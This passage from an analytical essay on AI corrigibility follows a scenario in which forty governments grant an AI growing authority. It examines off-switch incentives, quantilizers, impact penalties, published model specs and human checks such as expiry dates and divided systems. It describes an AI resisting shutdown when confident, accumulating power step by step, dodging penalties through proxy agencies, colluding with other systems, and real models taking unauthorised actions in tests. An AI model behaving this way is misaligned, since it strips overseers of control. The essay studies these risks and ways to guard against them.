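| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

In the last row, the robot has no incentive to defer, because when it is 99% sure its plan is good, it expects the human to block far more good plans than bad ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which a robot that is too certain what the human wants, and knows that the human errs, has less reason to allow a shutdown. With the stakes in the table and a 20% error rate, the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes about 89%. At 99%, it would defer only if the human was wrong less than about 2% of the time.

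Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to defer. If the harm from a bad plan were about 250 instead of 20, the robot should defer to the same fallible human even at 99% confidence. This is mildly encouraging for step 7, where a mistake could be enormous, but the system would have to estimate the harm from its own mistakes correctly.

None of this helps unless the system's goal is to do what the coalition wants. A system with the fixed goal of "fewer deaths" would have nothing to learn from the members about its goal. A system that was unsure of *w*, the number of deaths that a point of freedom is worth, would have a reason to ask the members before it restricted anybody's speech at step 5. But the members approved all eight steps in the scenario, so asking permission would stop none of the steps unless being asked made the members reconsider.

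The incentive matters more at the end of the story, when a new government wants its forces back, but it may be weak by then. After watching the members vote for sixteen years, the system may be confident that it knows what they want, and it may also rate their judgement poorly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the assumption behind the incentive, which is that the human knows what the plan is worth and the robot doesn't. But nobody in the coalition knows whether taking back an air-defence network will cause a war in ten years, and under step 5 the system influences what people hear about it.

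### Accepting correction even when confident

A corrigible system accepts shutdown without first working out whether it is a good idea. Anthropic asks for something close to this. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". A model with bad values could be just as confident as one with good values. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training is imperfect, so a model might have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

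The off-switch figures give an idea of how much value such a rule sacrifices. A robot that is 99% sure and defers anyway loses 9.7 − 7.88 = 1.82 on average if its confidence is justified. If the plan actually has only a 60% chance of being good, deferring gains 3.2 − (−2) = 5.2. The rule is therefore worth having if more than about a quarter of such confident robots actually have plans with only a 60% chance of being good. When bad plans can do more damage than this, the rule is worth having even if far fewer of the robots are overconfident.

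Versions of corrigibility differ in how much they require of a system. In Askell and Carlsmith's version, Claude may disagree with people who have the proper authority, but it must not work against them when they tell it to stop. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a more active version in OpenAI's rules, which say that models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and report any sign that oversight has broken down. The difference would show early in the peace scenario. A system with only the first duty would obey a shutdown order, but might never mention that the members were losing the ability to manage without it. A system that also had to report failures of oversight should warn them of this loss, for example when the last analyst retires.

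Neither version would stop any of the eight steps. A corrigible system takes on authority when the responsible people grant it and returns it when they ask. At step 8 those people become the coalition as a whole, so a system can ignore a shutdown order from one member and still be corrigible. It would obey a joint order if the members could agree on one.

People also disagree about what else a corrigible system should care about. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reports that several acquaintances prefer OpenAI's approach, which they describe as making models obey orders. They worry that Anthropic gives its models long-term goals, which could more easily lead a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows current instructions would have no such goals of its own. This worry is reasonable,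 but obedience loses much of its advantage if the current instruction is "reduce global conflict", because the coalition has then given the model a long-term goal.

### Picking from ordinary plans

Much of the danger in an incomplete goal comes from always choosing the highest-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a large set of ordinary plans, perhaps ones that competent diplomats would suggest, and ranks them by how well they should serve the goal. It then keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those plans at random.

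Choosing at random limits how likely the system is to pick any unusual plan. Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million would seize power, and that *q* is 1%, so the system chooses from the top 1% of plans. If the plan to seize power ranked first, a maximiser would always pick it, but the random choice would pick it with a probability of at most one in 10,000 (one in a million divided by one in a hundred).

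A smaller *q* gives better plans but less protection. At a *q* of one in a million, the system could be certain to seize power. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. A system that made a fresh choice every day for twenty years, with a one-in-10,000 risk each time, would have about a 52% chance of choosing to seize power at least once. The coalition would want to use a quantilizer only for a few large decisions, with people checking each plan, rather than for every decision in an air-defence network.

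The eight steps are harder to prevent because they aren't rare. Suppose 3% of diplomats' plans would give the system slightly more authority, and these plans save the most lives. The best 1% could then consist entirely of such plans, and the system would recommend more authority every time. The quantilizer guards against a sudden seizure of control, but it wouldn't stop any of the eight steps if diplomats commonly proposed them.

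If the designers keep adding recent plans to the collection of ordinary ones, then a few years after step 4 it will be full of plans in which the system directs sanctions. They could keep the later grants rare in the collection by freezing it as it stood before step 1. But the system's plans would then be about as good as those of the best diplomats of that time, and the coalition wanted a superintelligence because those diplomats hadn't ended the wars.

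### Charging for side effects

An *impact penalty* lowers a system's score when it changes the world in ways the task didn't call for. It is attractive for a goal as broad as "reduce global conflict" because the designers don't have to list everything they want to protect.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures impact by how much harder it becomes to reach other possible states of the world. The penalty is the average loss in reachability across those states, relative to a baseline. Suppose reachability shrinks by a tenth for every year it takes to reach a state. If step 7 lengthened the time members need to take back launch authority from one year to ten, the reachability of the state where they hold it again would fall from 0.9 to about 0.35, a loss of 0.55.

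That would be one loss averaged over an enormous number of states, so it would barely affect the result. The paper suggests giving more weight to the states that people value most, so somebody would have to decide that self-command matters. The measure also counts the time needed to reach a state, but not what is lost along the way. If members could take back their weapons within a year, but only by fighting a war, the penalty would still count the change as almost fully reversible.

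Relative reachability has another gap for this purpose because it measures what the *agent* can still bring about and penalizes only losses. A system that gains a veto over forty arsenals can bring about more than before, so it might receive no penalty unless the designers measured what people can bring about.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, charges for gains as well. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the method, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a clear statement of it. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can have little to do with the task. Before acting, the system estimates how well it could pursue each of them after the action, and how well after doing nothing. The penalty is the total of the differences, whether up or down:

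PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = sum over all auxiliary goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

Here *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *a*₀ doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ the score the system could then expect on goal *i*. The system's reward *R* for the task becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

SCALE is a reference amount, such as the total of the scores after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the system is.

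Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: cheap copper, more ships at sea and taller buildings. Without the launch veto, the system could score 40, 50 and 60 on them. With it, the scores would be 70, 65 and 60, because governments would make large concessions to whoever controls their arsenals. The penalty is 30 + 15 + 0 = 45, and dividing by 150, the total score without the veto, gives 0.3. In the earlier arithmetic, step 7 reduced war deaths by about 5.2 points of their starting level. The system would therefore decline step 7 if λ were above about 17 and accept it below that. The penalty applies without anyone having to tell the system that vetoes are dangerous. But λ plays much the same part as *w*, so the coalition again has to choose a number that it would be reluctant to discuss.

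The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to achieve various goals, works in both simple and complex simulated environments. For the penalty to work in the real world, a superintelligence would have to estimate its own future abilities. It might also avoid the penalty by increasing the power of an agency that always follows its advice, since its own measured abilities would hardly change.

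### What the penalty compares against

Whether an impact penalty catches small steps that add up depends on its baseline. The same is true of the coalition's limits on lost reversibility. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it could allow all eight steps one at a time. A penalty measured from the original starting point would grow with each step until the system had to refuse one.

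Measuring change from the starting point also gives the system a bad incentive, because the world changes for reasons unconnected with the system. If two countries decide to merge, or a dictatorship falls, the world moves away from its starting point and the penalty grows, so the system has a reason to prevent such changes. This is called *interference* in the work on relative reachability.

The designers could instead compare the present with the world as it would be if the system had never acted. Changes that other people make would then appear in both worlds and add nothing to the system's penalty. But this baseline gives the system an incentive to cancel the effects of its own success, which is called *offsetting*. If the system ended a war and refugees returned to their farms, it could lower its penalty by emptying the farms again, because they would have been empty without its help.

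Designers like to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment because this avoids both problems. But *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that this comparison doesn't penalize harm that doing nothing would also cause. It gives the example of a car on a winding road, which will leave the road if the driver does nothing. Step 6 creates the same difficulty. Once the system runs air defence, doing nothing for an hour leaves forty countries exposed, so the baseline now includes the members' dependence on the system.

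No single baseline meets all the coalition's needs. The system could use the moment-by-moment comparison for its own actions, where interference and offsetting would do the most damage, while people measure its total authority from the starting point. If a dictatorship falls without the system's help, people can recognise that and leave the change out of the calculation.

### What developers write down

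AI companies now publish model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight open problems in writing them. The three specs in the table below all deal with power, scope and shutdown. The first row's entries on power and scope come from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). OpenAI's entry on self-preservation and resources comes from the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), and its other entries reflect the revision of 29 October 2026. Microsoft published its draft in September, and its entries are based on THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

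| Document | Acquiring power | Exceeding the task | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and be willing to turn down power | Stay within what people have asked for and authorised | Don't undermine it, even when confident |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Don't pursue self-preservation or resources as ends in themselves | Control side effects unless the user decides otherwise, and don't evade limits by delegating | Actively support it |
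| Microsoft's draft code | Put human control above capability and autonomy | Fail the task before working around the rules | Accept it |

Anthropic and OpenAI use their documents in training, but Microsoft doesn't yet. Askell and Carlsmith write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, although it covers only Anthropic's general-access models and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries in the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and is testing other training methods. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft plans to use a revised code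 to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic's rules on power are the most relevant to the scenario, because they cover power that people offer to an AI. The January 2026 constitution judges whether power is legitimate partly by how somebody gains it, whether they are open about it, and whether others can still contest or undo it. Steps 1 to 7 do well on the first two tests, since forty governments vote in public, but step 8 does badly on the third. Anthropic also expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but considers giving them irrevocable power a much more serious step, to be avoided for now if possible. A system that followed these rules would probably accept the early grants and refuse step 8. It could still go wrong in the middle of the sequence, because each step makes its power a little harder to take back, and no single step is obviously the irreversible one.

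OpenAI's rule against seeking resources as ends in themselves doesn't cover a system that seeks them as *means*, which is what the convergence thesis predicts. A system that asks for more satellites because satellites prevent wars wouldn't break the rule. The rule on side effects would help, since in *Our approach to the Model Spec* OpenAI expects models to fill in missing details while carefully controlling what else they change. But the October revision lets users override that rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an AI model's assessment that users could already do this. In the scenario, the coalition is the user, and it would waive the rule whenever a war broke out.

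The Spec also warns against a model that privately decides what people "really" want and acts on that. The model should point out consequences they may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. Before step 5, a system that did this would tell the governments how much they were about to give up, and it would help if they voted for the step anyway. This protects members who haven't thought about what they would lose, but it wouldn't stop any step that well-informed members still wanted.

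Under Microsoft's draft, a system at step 3 that saw a ceasefire collapsing would have to report failure rather than exceed its authority. That would keep it from taking over sanctions by itself. But if it honestly reported that it could have saved ten thousand people with a little more authority, the report would be a very strong argument for step 4.

Written rules limit a model only if it follows them, and in recent tests some models from companies with published rules still took unauthorised actions. The coalition should treat such rules as a specification and test whether the system it receives meets them.

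### Limits that people keep

The remaining limits apply to the governments, so they can work even if the system has the wrong goal. The simplest is an expiry date. Suppose a grant needs 22 of the 40 votes to begin, lapses after three years, and needs 27 votes for renewal. In the earlier example of ceasefire penalties, 24 governments wanted to keep the penalties and 16 didn't, so opponents could never repeal them. With an expiry date, the penalties would lapse unless their supporters found three more votes.

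Expiry dates don't prevent any of the first seven steps, but they make each one temporary. They are hard to combine with step 8, because a government that planned an invasion could wait for the system's authority to run out. The launch veto would also have to lapse for all forty members at the same moment. An expiry date also has little effect if nobody else can do the system's work. If air defence would fail when the system's authority expired, members would vote to renew that authority whatever they thought of the system. To avoid this, they would need to have human crews run the network for a month before each vote, and to accept that the crews will do it less well.

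The coalition could also put weapons, money and communications under three separate AI systems, each with different people in charge. This would leave steps 4 to 7 in place, but no single system would control all three. Foreign ministers who wanted to withdraw from the air-defence network could then organise over channels that the network's AI didn't control and pay for new radars with money that it couldn't freeze.

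If each system had an independent 5% chance of abusing its authority, the chance that all three would do so would be one in 8,000, compared with 5% for a single system that held everything. The chance that at least one would do so is higher, about 14%, so the coalition would accept more small failures to avoid a total one. The benefit depends on the systems failing independently. A 1% chance of a fault that all three share, perhaps because their developers used the same training data, would make total failure about eighty times as likely. Three capable systems might also cooperate with one another, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

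Failures caused by separation would create pressure to undo it. Sooner or later an attack would succeed because the system monitoring payments hadn't shared information with the one monitoring airspace. An inquiry would recommend that they share information, and after the next attack another inquiry might recommend a joint command. Each recommendation could be sensible, but together they would recreate the single system.

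Someone therefore has to check the total authority that AI systems hold. A review body could do this every two years, comparing that total with the original starting point and blocking any new step that would breach the 70% floor. Under the earlier figures, it would block step 3. Because it would meet on a fixed schedule, it would also catch losses that nobody voted for.

The reviewers would need their own analysts, their own data and the power to order a trial withdrawal. The members could still overrule them. Requiring 35 votes would make that harder, but after a year with many war deaths, 35 governments might be ready to vote against the reviewers.
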